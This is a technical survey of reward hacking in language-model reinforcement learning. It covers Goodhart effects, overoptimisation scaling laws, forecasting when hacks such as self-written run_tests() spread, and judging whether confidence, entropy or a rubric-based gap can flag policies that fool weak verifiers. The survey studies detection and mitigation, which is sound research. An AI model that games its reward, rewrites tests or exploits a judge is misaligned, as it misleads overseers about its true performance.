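A scorer can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the rollouts that optimisation selects. Suppose a rollout's true reward V and the scorer's error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is U = V + X. *Best-of-n sampling*, the simplest form of optimisation against a scorer, generates n rollouts, here 100, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

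The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the winner's expected proxy reward is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. V and X contribute equally to the variance of U, so on average half of the winner's score is true reward and half is error, about 1.77 points each.

The scorer hasn't changed. Its expected error on a random rollout is still zero, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.71. An engineer who validated it on random rollouts would find no bias, but would then overestimate the true reward of the highest-scoring rollout by a factor of two.

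More generally, if a rollout has a proxy reward of u, its expected true reward is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Halving the standard deviation of the error reduces the error's share of the winner's score from 50% to 20%, while doubling the standard deviation raises that share to 80%.

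Normally distributed, independent errors exaggerate progress but don't reverse it. The winner's expected true reward is 1.09 with 10 samples, 1.77 with 100 and 2.72 with 10,000. Other kinds of error can reverse it. For example, suppose the scorer is perfect except on 1% of rollouts, which contain a trick that scores higher than every honest rollout but has a true reward of 0. As the number of samples grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the winner's expected true reward goes from 1.39 with 10 samples to a peak of about 1.53 with 25, then falls to 0.92 with 100. With 1,000 samples, the expected true reward is practically zero because almost every batch contains the trick.

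### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can't be relied on when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model. For any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy then reaches the target within the budget.

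The policy in their proof behaves normally most of the time and occasionally produces a rollout with an enormous score. Choose a threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. These rollouts add at least about c to the average score, because each is worth more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(U > t)],

which goes to zero as t grows.

For example, let the probability of a score above t be 1/t³, and let c be 5. With t = 1,000, the policy has to produce such scores in 0.5% of rollouts, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00014 nats. The true reward hardly changes, since nearly all the rollouts are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the scores were standard normal, raising their average by 5 would require a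 divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

When the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, they prove the opposite, that the best policy's true reward grows without bound as engineers weaken the penalty. The shape of the error distribution can therefore matter more than the average size of the errors. A validation set of a few thousand rollouts provides little information about that shape, because the errors that matter most may occur once in a million rollouts.

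The result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured also looked mostly light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. If a policy produced the best text from that search in 1% of rollouts, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03.

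Scores from a test suite with a maximum of 3.5 points can't have a heavy tail, but policies still hack test suites. In the rare trick above, the errors are bounded but fall on worthless rollouts, so error and true reward are not independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence caused the declines Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

### Overoptimisation curves

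Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked their gold scores.

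Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the later damage. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

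Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, yet it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

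These curves describe small GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might break down once policies could manipulate the scorer. The pattern does extend to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

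An engineer could use such a curve to decide when to stop, but drawing it takes a gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule that needs only the number of labels. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

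where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling and only more labels can. Labels raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the limit on K from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain by 37%.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the peak gold score did grow roughly as √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted almost as well for that proxy, with an R² of 0.990, but the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the rule remains untested on a policy in training.

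### How quickly old labels lose their value

Reweighting gives each labelled rollout from before training the weight w = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). Overlap formally holds because a language model assigns every text a nonzero probability, but a few rollouts soon have nearly all the weight.

The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. The weights average 1 under the starting model, so with many labels the effective sample size is about the number of labels divided by the average of w².

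Suppose that log w is normally distributed under the starting model with variance s². Its mean must be −s²/2 for w to average 1. Under the current policy its mean is +s²/2, and this mean is the KL divergence by definition. The average of w² is exp(s²), which gives

effective share = exp(−s²) = exp(−2 × KL).

The log weights of real rollouts may not be normal, but the effective share is at most exp(−KL) for any distribution. This is because the average of w² under the starting model equals the average of w under the current policy, which is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality.

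| KL divergence (nats) | What 100,000 labels are worth, normal log weights | The most they can be worth, any weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,500 | 36,800 |
| 2 | 1,830 | 13,500 |
| 3 | 248 | 4,980 |
| 5 | about 5 | 674 |

Five nats is a small distance for long rollouts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A policy that differs from the starting model by 0.01 nats per token reaches 10 nats after 1,000 tokens.

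The effective sample size can also be high when the labels are useless. Suppose a trick occurs in one in a million of the starting model's rollouts and in 90% of the current policy's. A set of 100,000 labelled rollouts from the starting model has a 90% chance of containing no example of the trick. If it contains none, every weight is about 0.1, and because the weights are all equal, the formula gives an effective sample size of 100,000. The estimate then describes only the 10% of current rollouts that don't use the trick. Checking the average weight catches this problem. The average should be about 1, and an average of 0.1 means that 90% of what the policy now does is missing from the reference set. The check can't show whether the missing part is hacking or a new skill.

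### Retraining the scorer as the policy moves

Engineers can also correct the reward model during training without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that if no reward model in the chosen class can reproduce human judgement exactly, one fitted to the starting model's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy, even with unlimited labels. Their method pauses training at intervals to refit the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy.

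On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. Reweighting probably explains little of this gain. Each label compares two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios, which reduces the effective sample size even more than in the table. To control the variance, the researchers used a form of the weight that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 10 into 1.002, so no comparison counted for noticeably more than usual.

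The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty from the starting model to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new anchor alone 67.5%, and the full three-stage method 71.7%. The new anchor alone therefore gave almost two-thirds of the improvement, with no change to the reward model. Full-strength weights did work in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where overlap is much easier to keep.

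Fresh labels avoid the problem of weights. In *iterated* reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses from the latest policy, and developers train a new reward model on the results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained under every design they tested.

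That pattern is close to what Gao and colleagues predicted. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula gives a gold score b·d·log k higher than a single round would. The second round adds 0.69·b·d and the fourth only 0.29·b·d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The extra term does not reduce the part of the error that comes from noise.

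Wolf and colleagues also found that reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained only on the latest round. This fits the worry about cycles in performative prediction, since a reward model trained only on new data may become vulnerable again to an old exploit. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest. When they continued from the previous policy, later rounds often failed to undo the damage, even with a better reward model. If reward hacking is detected late, repairing the reward model may therefore not be enough to repair the policy.

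### Predicting the onset before training

The hump-shaped curves give little information about when hacking will take over in a particular run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this onset before the run starts, defining it as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. They predict a distribution of onset times because repeated runs with identical settings can reach that point at very different times.

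SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, only the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack, or something else, instead of modeling the network's billions of parameters. The starting probabilities come from rollouts of the untrained policy. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the training plan specifies, samples outcomes from their current probabilities, and computes each outcome's advantage much as GRPO does. The outcomes then shift the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.

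The shift works on log-odds. For each prompt, let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of hacking relative to "something else"; a second such number tracks correct rollouts. Leaving out a momentum term that smooths the changes, one step is

Δ_new = Δ + η(A·Δ + c),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and c depend on the outcomes just drawn. A strengthens or weakens tendencies that training has already produced. The term c introduces new ones, for instance when a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacking likelier on another. Deng and colleagues fit these effects to the recorded outcomes of a few real reference runs. They then simulate a new training plan 100 times to obtain its distribution of onsets.

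To test this, they collected 325 training runs with 33 settings and more than 19.3 million rollouts, which used about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs trained Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B on Leetcode problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the policy could write its own run_tests(), the loophole that Wong and colleagues had studied. In the other 20, it could memorise the examples printed in the problem.

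In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model and predicted the onset for eight training plans with the larger model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the eight plans was 0.85. Estimating each plan's onset from five real runs of that plan gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

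Eight plans are few for a correlation, and one of them had an error of zero for both methods. Runs in which hacking never reaches the threshold count as having their onset at the final step, which probably explains the zero. Without this plan, the average error is 12.9%. SimHack was also barely better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached their onset. That step would matter most to someone who wants to stop before hacking spreads.

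How often a policy hacked before training did not determine when the onset came. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than policies that had hardly hacked. The onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt, perhaps because a step with more rollouts is more likely to include a hack. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of containing a hack, a step with 256 rollouts has a 23% chance of producing at least one, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance.

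The order of the prompts had a large effect on when hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. GRPO's advantages support this explanation. A hack that is the only success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, but only 0.9 if eight of the other attempts solve the problem. The researchers used SimHack to choose four prompt orders that should delay hacking, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

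SimHack still needs an oracle to label its reference runs. The detector for the run_tests() loophole compares the policy's tests with a trusted test suite and a reference solution. It also counts a correct program as a hack if the program includes a harmful test function, so some of the "hacks" may solve the problem, even at the onset. The new plan must draw on the same pool of prompts as the reference runs. Within those limits, engineers can use the forecast to decide when to expect a known hack and concentrate their audits. If the detector missed a hack, the reference data would include it as a correct solution or an ordinary failure, and the forecast would leave it out.

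## Does the model's confidence reveal reward hacking?

A forecast like SimHack's covers only the hacks that engineers can already detect. A model's confidence might also reveal unfamiliar ones, since the model assigns probabilities to all its outputs and engineers can read these without labeling new rollouts. If a judge became less certain whenever a policy fooled it, a fall in its confidence would indicate hacking. Engineers who monitor deployed classifiers go further and use confidence to estimate accuracy.

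### Turning confidence into accuracy

Let s(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its own prediction on input x. The simplest estimator, *average confidence*, is

estimated accuracy = mean of s(x) over the new inputs.

This works if the classifier is calibrated on the new inputs, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers usually recalibrate them on labelled reference data first. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

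*Difference of confidences* (DoC) starts from the known accuracy on the reference data and adds the change in confidence:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy + (mean s on new inputs − mean s on reference inputs).

If a classifier is always ten points too confident, the ten points cancel and cause no error in DoC. DoC's error equals the change in the classifier's overconfidence.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues introduced, counts predictions instead of averaging them:

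1. Choose a score for each prediction, either s(x) or the negative entropy Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the classifier's probabilities for all the classes.
2. On the reference data, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs scoring below t equals the error rate.
3. On the new data, take the share of inputs scoring above t as the estimated accuracy.

The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. ATC's error is exactly

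estimated − true accuracy = (share wrong but above t) − (share right but below t).

The choice of t makes these two shares equal on the reference data, and ATC remains accurate as long as they stay equal.

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators mostly on image classifiers. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. These results are after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

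| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes such as newly collected photos | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruption such as blur | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Reward hacking most resembles the shifts in the last two rows, where the classes stay the same but include kinds of members that the reference data lacked, such as a new breed under the label "dog". ATC was still the best of these methods there, with errors of 11 to 18 points. On one such data set, Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of other shifts to fit a regression from DoC's estimates to true accuracy. This cut DoC's error on unfamiliar kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was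 lower, at 10.2 points, without any such fitting.

They also prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple setting where a classifier relies on a misleading feature and only the reliability of that feature changes. If the new inputs are also closer to the classifier's decision boundary, ATC can overestimate accuracy. ATC also often overestimated accuracy in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

### A judge that is sure of the hacks

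Suppose a language model judges rollouts as pass or fail, and reviewers check 1,000 of its verdicts before training and find that 80% are right. ATC then sets the threshold so that 200 of those verdicts fall below it. Later in training, only 50 of 1,000 new verdicts fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 95%. But suppose 300 of the 950 confident verdicts are passes for hacks, the other 650 are right, and the 50 uncertain ones are wrong. The true accuracy is then 65%. In the formula above, 30% of verdicts are wrong but above the threshold and none are right but below it, which accounts for the full 30-point gap.

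This is the judge's accuracy, and the policy's success rate can be even lower. If the judge passed 900 of the 1,000 rollouts and all 350 of its errors were false passes, only 55% of the rollouts actually succeeded. An engineer using ATC's figure of 5% errors would have put the success rate at 85%.

The other two estimators fail in the same way. If the judge's mean confidence matched its accuracy at 80% and then rose to 95%, average confidence and DoC would both estimate its accuracy at 95%, even if its accuracy hadn't changed. Temperature scaling doesn't help ATC here either, because for a pass-or-fail judge it leaves the ranking of the verdicts by confidence unchanged.

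Training can raise a judge's confidence. If the proxy reward is the judge's probability of a pass, a hack that gets 0.99 beats an honest solution that gets 0.7, so training directly optimises the policy for the judge's confidence. The pressure is similar if the judge samples its verdict, since a rollout that passes 60% of the time gets a lower average reward than one that nearly always passes. This pressure disappears if the judge passes everything above a fixed cut-off, although hacks that the judge confidently passes can still spread. Rising confidence is therefore not evidence against reward hacking, though a fall is worth investigating.

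### Recalibrating for the new data

A more recent method tries to correct the confidence itself. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) presented Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which works on binary classifiers for tabular data. It has four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell new inputs from reference inputs. Its probability q(x) that an input is new gives a weight for each reference input, w(x) = (n_ref/n_new) × q(x)/(1 − q(x)), where n_ref and n_new are the numbers of inputs. The weight estimates how much more common such an input has become.
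2. On the labelled reference data, fit a function c that converts the monitored classifier's raw score into the probability that the label is 1, counting each input w(x) times.
3. Apply c to the scores of the new inputs.
4. Average the expected result. For accuracy, a prediction of 1 contributes c and a prediction of 0 contributes 1 − c.

In their preprint, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) compared PAPE with other methods on 959 combinations of models and US census data. They measured errors in units of the sampling error for 2,000 observations. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.62 units, compared with 1.58 for ATC, 1.13 for DoC, 1.04 for plain reweighting of the reference labels, and 0.97 for PAPE. For the F1 score, which combines false positives and missed positives, ATC was worse than assuming no change. ATC's large lead on images did not carry over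 to census data, so success on one kind of data is weak evidence of success on another, including rollouts, which differ from both.

PAPE can correct a judge that has become overconfident, provided the reference data contain the hack. Suppose 95% of the judge's confident passes before training were genuine and 5% were hacks, and hacks later grow to 40% of confident passes. PAPE should then weight each reference hack by 8 and each genuine pass by 0.63, which lowers the corrected probability for a confident pass to 60%, the true rate. If the reference data contain no hacks, every confident pass in them is genuine, so the corrected probability is 100% whatever the weights. If the second classifier can't tell hacks from honest work, the weights stay near 1 and the estimate stays near 95%.

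Białek and colleagues acknowledge that PAPE assumes covariate shift with overlap. Covariate shift is still the usual assumption in this field, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

### How scorers behave on unfamiliar responses

When a reward model compares two responses, its confidence is the probability it assigns to the higher-scoring one being better, which is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) for scores r₁ > r₂. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023), an early study, randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in prompts and summaries, then measured how well one reward model's confidence matched its accuracy.

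The reward model's accuracy fell as the damage increased. With light damage to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence dropped closer to accuracy, and the model was better calibrated than on the original summaries. Damaging the prompts had much less effect. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected, which suggests the model relied largely on the response alone.

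A policy held near its starting point by a KL penalty probably produces fluent, only slightly unfamiliar responses, the kind on which confidence was least trustworthy. The comparison is loose, though, because a policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, while random words aren't chosen to exploit it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for the accuracy of language-model judges. The researchers asked several judges whether responses from an untrained policy met particular criteria, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The worst judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 62% of medical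 criteria and wrongly marked 37% of all medical criteria as met. An engineer could use such a figure as ATC's reference accuracy, but it describes the judge before the policy has started to optimise against it. When Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies, the judges' errors multiplied.

### Entropy falls in honest training too

The policy's confidence is a different signal from the scorer's. The usual measure is *entropy*. At each position in a rollout, the policy gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy is

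H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

averaged over positions. It is zero when the policy is certain of every token.

Entropy falls steeply in ordinary reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw this in run after run unless they intervened, and fitted the relation

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance on the test tasks and a and b are constants for a given set-up. Under this formula, performance can't rise above b − a, the value at zero entropy. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, entropy had dropped by 73% after the first twelfth of training, by which time the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. An alarm for falling entropy would have gone off during the most productive part of these runs.

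The mechanism explains why. Let Δz(v) be the amount by which an update changes the raw output, or *logit*, for token v. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v)),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. The change in a logit is roughly proportional to the token's advantage. Rewarding tokens that are already likely makes the covariance positive and reduces entropy. Rewarding rare tokens does the opposite, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also explains. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

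A hack usually starts as a rare choice. If the policy hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the entropy of the choice between hacking and solving is 0.008 nats. This entropy peaks at 0.69 when the policy hacks half the time, and returns to 0.008 when the policy hacks 999 times in 1,000. A hack spreading through a run could therefore cause a temporary rise in entropy, but so could a legitimate new method replacing an old one.

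Entropy also depends on technical settings. The *Recipe* (2025) of verl, a training library, describes runs in which one of the remedies of Cui and colleagues kept entropy more than ten times higher than the plateau of standard GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model's average test score was 52.2 with the remedy, compared with 45.8 with GRPO. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) prevented entropy from declining by changing only the upper limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2, entropy rose during training.

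The relation between entropy and performance also varies across tasks. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, the rank correlation between its entropy and its average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and close to zero on several mathematics tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes runs where low entropy went with productive sharpening. It recommends interpreting entropy together with validation results, which is sound advice but requires labels.

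### Why trained policies become overconfident

Even a scorer that makes no mistakes can leave the policy badly calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it on a 2024 competition. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also grouped its answers by confidence and averaged the excess of confidence over accuracy, counting only groups where confidence was higher. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

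An average-confidence estimate could therefore have been up to 36 points too high at the end of training, even without reward hacking. If the model was overconfident in every group, DoC's error would have been only five points, because that is how much the overconfidence grew. But DoC could give the same estimate for a hacked run as for an unhacked one, since confidence can rise by ten points whether the policy learns to solve problems or to fool the scorer.

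Ma and colleagues explain the rise by noting that the expected reward for a prompt is the total probability of its accepted responses, so the policy can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. They conclude that every optimal policy does this, which is too strong, because spreading the probability over several accepted responses earns the same reward. Still, the reward does not favour spreading it. A policy that is nearly certain on its training prompts is likely to be nearly certain on similar prompts, including ones where the right answer is different.

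GRPO can also make a model's confidence less reliable for ranking its answers. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. A confidence threshold, such as the one ATC uses, separates right answers from wrong ones less well after such a change.

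Some methods train the policy to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) improved calibration in this way. A common form of the reward is

r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the best c is p, and the expected reward is then p², so the policy gains from being right as well as from being honest about its chances. Dropping the first r would create a new loophole. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn the maximum. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions that exclude such loopholes.

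Calibration training doesn't solve the original problem, because without an oracle, r has to come from the scorer. The policy then learns to state the probability that the scorer will accept its answer, which is 100% for a reliable hack.

### What happens when confidence is the reward

Optimising confidence tests more directly whether it is a sign of correctness. Several groups have trained models with confidence as the only reward, hoping to do without labels altogether. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used negative entropy as the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*, the average divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the policy's predictions. The paper reported that Intuitor avoided collapse, while training on raw log-probabilities went wrong quickly.

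Later and longer runs show the limits of this approach. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on confidence and on majority votes. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. In the most extreme case, reported in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Intuitor trained two small models whose self-certainty kept increasing while their accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

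He et al. attribute both phases to *sharpening*, in which training amplifies the answers that the model already prefers. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer to each problem 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time. The favourite is right on 70% of problems, and the alternative is right on the rest. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Complete sharpening raises this to 70% without labels, but confidence is then 100% on every problem, including the 30% that the model now always gets wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that with majority-vote rewards, the policy converges on its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

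Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at 70%, so it can't explain a fall to zero. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the fall to training on each problem pushing the parameters in a common direction. Its measurements of the untrained model could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but they predicted whether a run would collapse no better than assuming that every run would.

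The gains also depend on the starting model. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that base models, which begin with higher entropy, benefited more than models tuned to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues improved on Intuitor by ranking each response's tokens from most to least certain and rewarding the response only if it was more certain than most others at several points in that ranking. Across 12 benchmarks, their final version of one small model averaged 39.2%, against 34.5% for Intuitor and 24.0% before training. Intuitor's figure comes from its best checkpoint, which the researchers chose with labelled validation data, and they could not have used its self-certainty to decide when to stop training.

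Developers who want to use confidence as a monitor should therefore leave it out of the reward. Even then, confidence can mislead, because models trained with ordinary GRPO still make confident errors.

### Weak and strong judges under optimisation

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, found a more useful signal in the policy's probabilities. They trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and a language model (the *verifier*) judged which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

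The four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in each of the two fields, once with the weak verifier GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 test questions, but these grades did not affect the training.

They looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

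exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejected) / (weight of all new credits).

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

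The rise may partly reflect how the measure works. When honest progress slows, there are fewer genuine new credits, so criteria on which the verifier wavers make up more of the total even if the policy exploits it no more than before. But the policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

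Some of the 15–21% could be the panel's own mistakes. When tested against medical experts' verdicts on other answers, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and the weak verifier 76.3, so the panel is a clear improvement on the weak verifier but not on the strong one.

Most of the exploitation was undramatic. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits and found that in 36%, the answer satisfied only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29%, it accepted a point that was only related to the criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. An answer can mention a drug but omit the dose without making the policy or the judge uncertain.

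### Comparing the policy with its own best effort

The panel needs three expensive judgements for every criterion, so the researchers also devised the *self-internalization gap*, a signal that needs no judge. It uses the same policy with two prompts. One contains only the question, as in training, and the other adds the rubric and instructions to follow it without mentioning it.

The version with the rubric writes ten answers o to each of the 300 questions. The policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, once without the rubric (ℓ_prompt) and once with it (ℓ_cond). The gap is

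Δ = average of [ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_cond(o)].

The gap is normally negative because the answers were generated with the rubric and are more probable with it. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2, and a typical token is about 1.2 times as probable with the rubric as without it. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

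In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for much of a run can easily correlate highly, so the turning points are better evidence. The gap came closest to zero in the middle of training with the weak verifier and then stalled or widened, but it kept closing until the end with the strong verifier. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did, while the weak verifier's own reward gave no reason to stop training.

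An engineer could therefore save checkpoints and keep the one with the largest gap. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, this method picked the checkpoint with the highest panel reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and one 75 steps too early for the largest policy. The panel reward of the chosen checkpoints was at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45–1.81% below when choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The difference is small on this measure because the panel reward declined only slightly after its peak.

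The gap probably succeeds because of two features that raw confidence lacks. First, it is a difference between two log-probabilities, so it stays the same if training makes the policy more certain in general and adds 0.3 to both. Second, it uses the probability the policy assigns to answers written to satisfy the rubric, whereas raw confidence uses the policy's current answers and so rises as hacks become more common. If training shifts the policy toward other answers that score well with a weak verifier, the answers written for the rubric become less probable and the gap widens. The rubric also supplies knowledge of the task that the scores lack, so the result doesn't conflict with the proof that scores and rollouts can't determine true performance.

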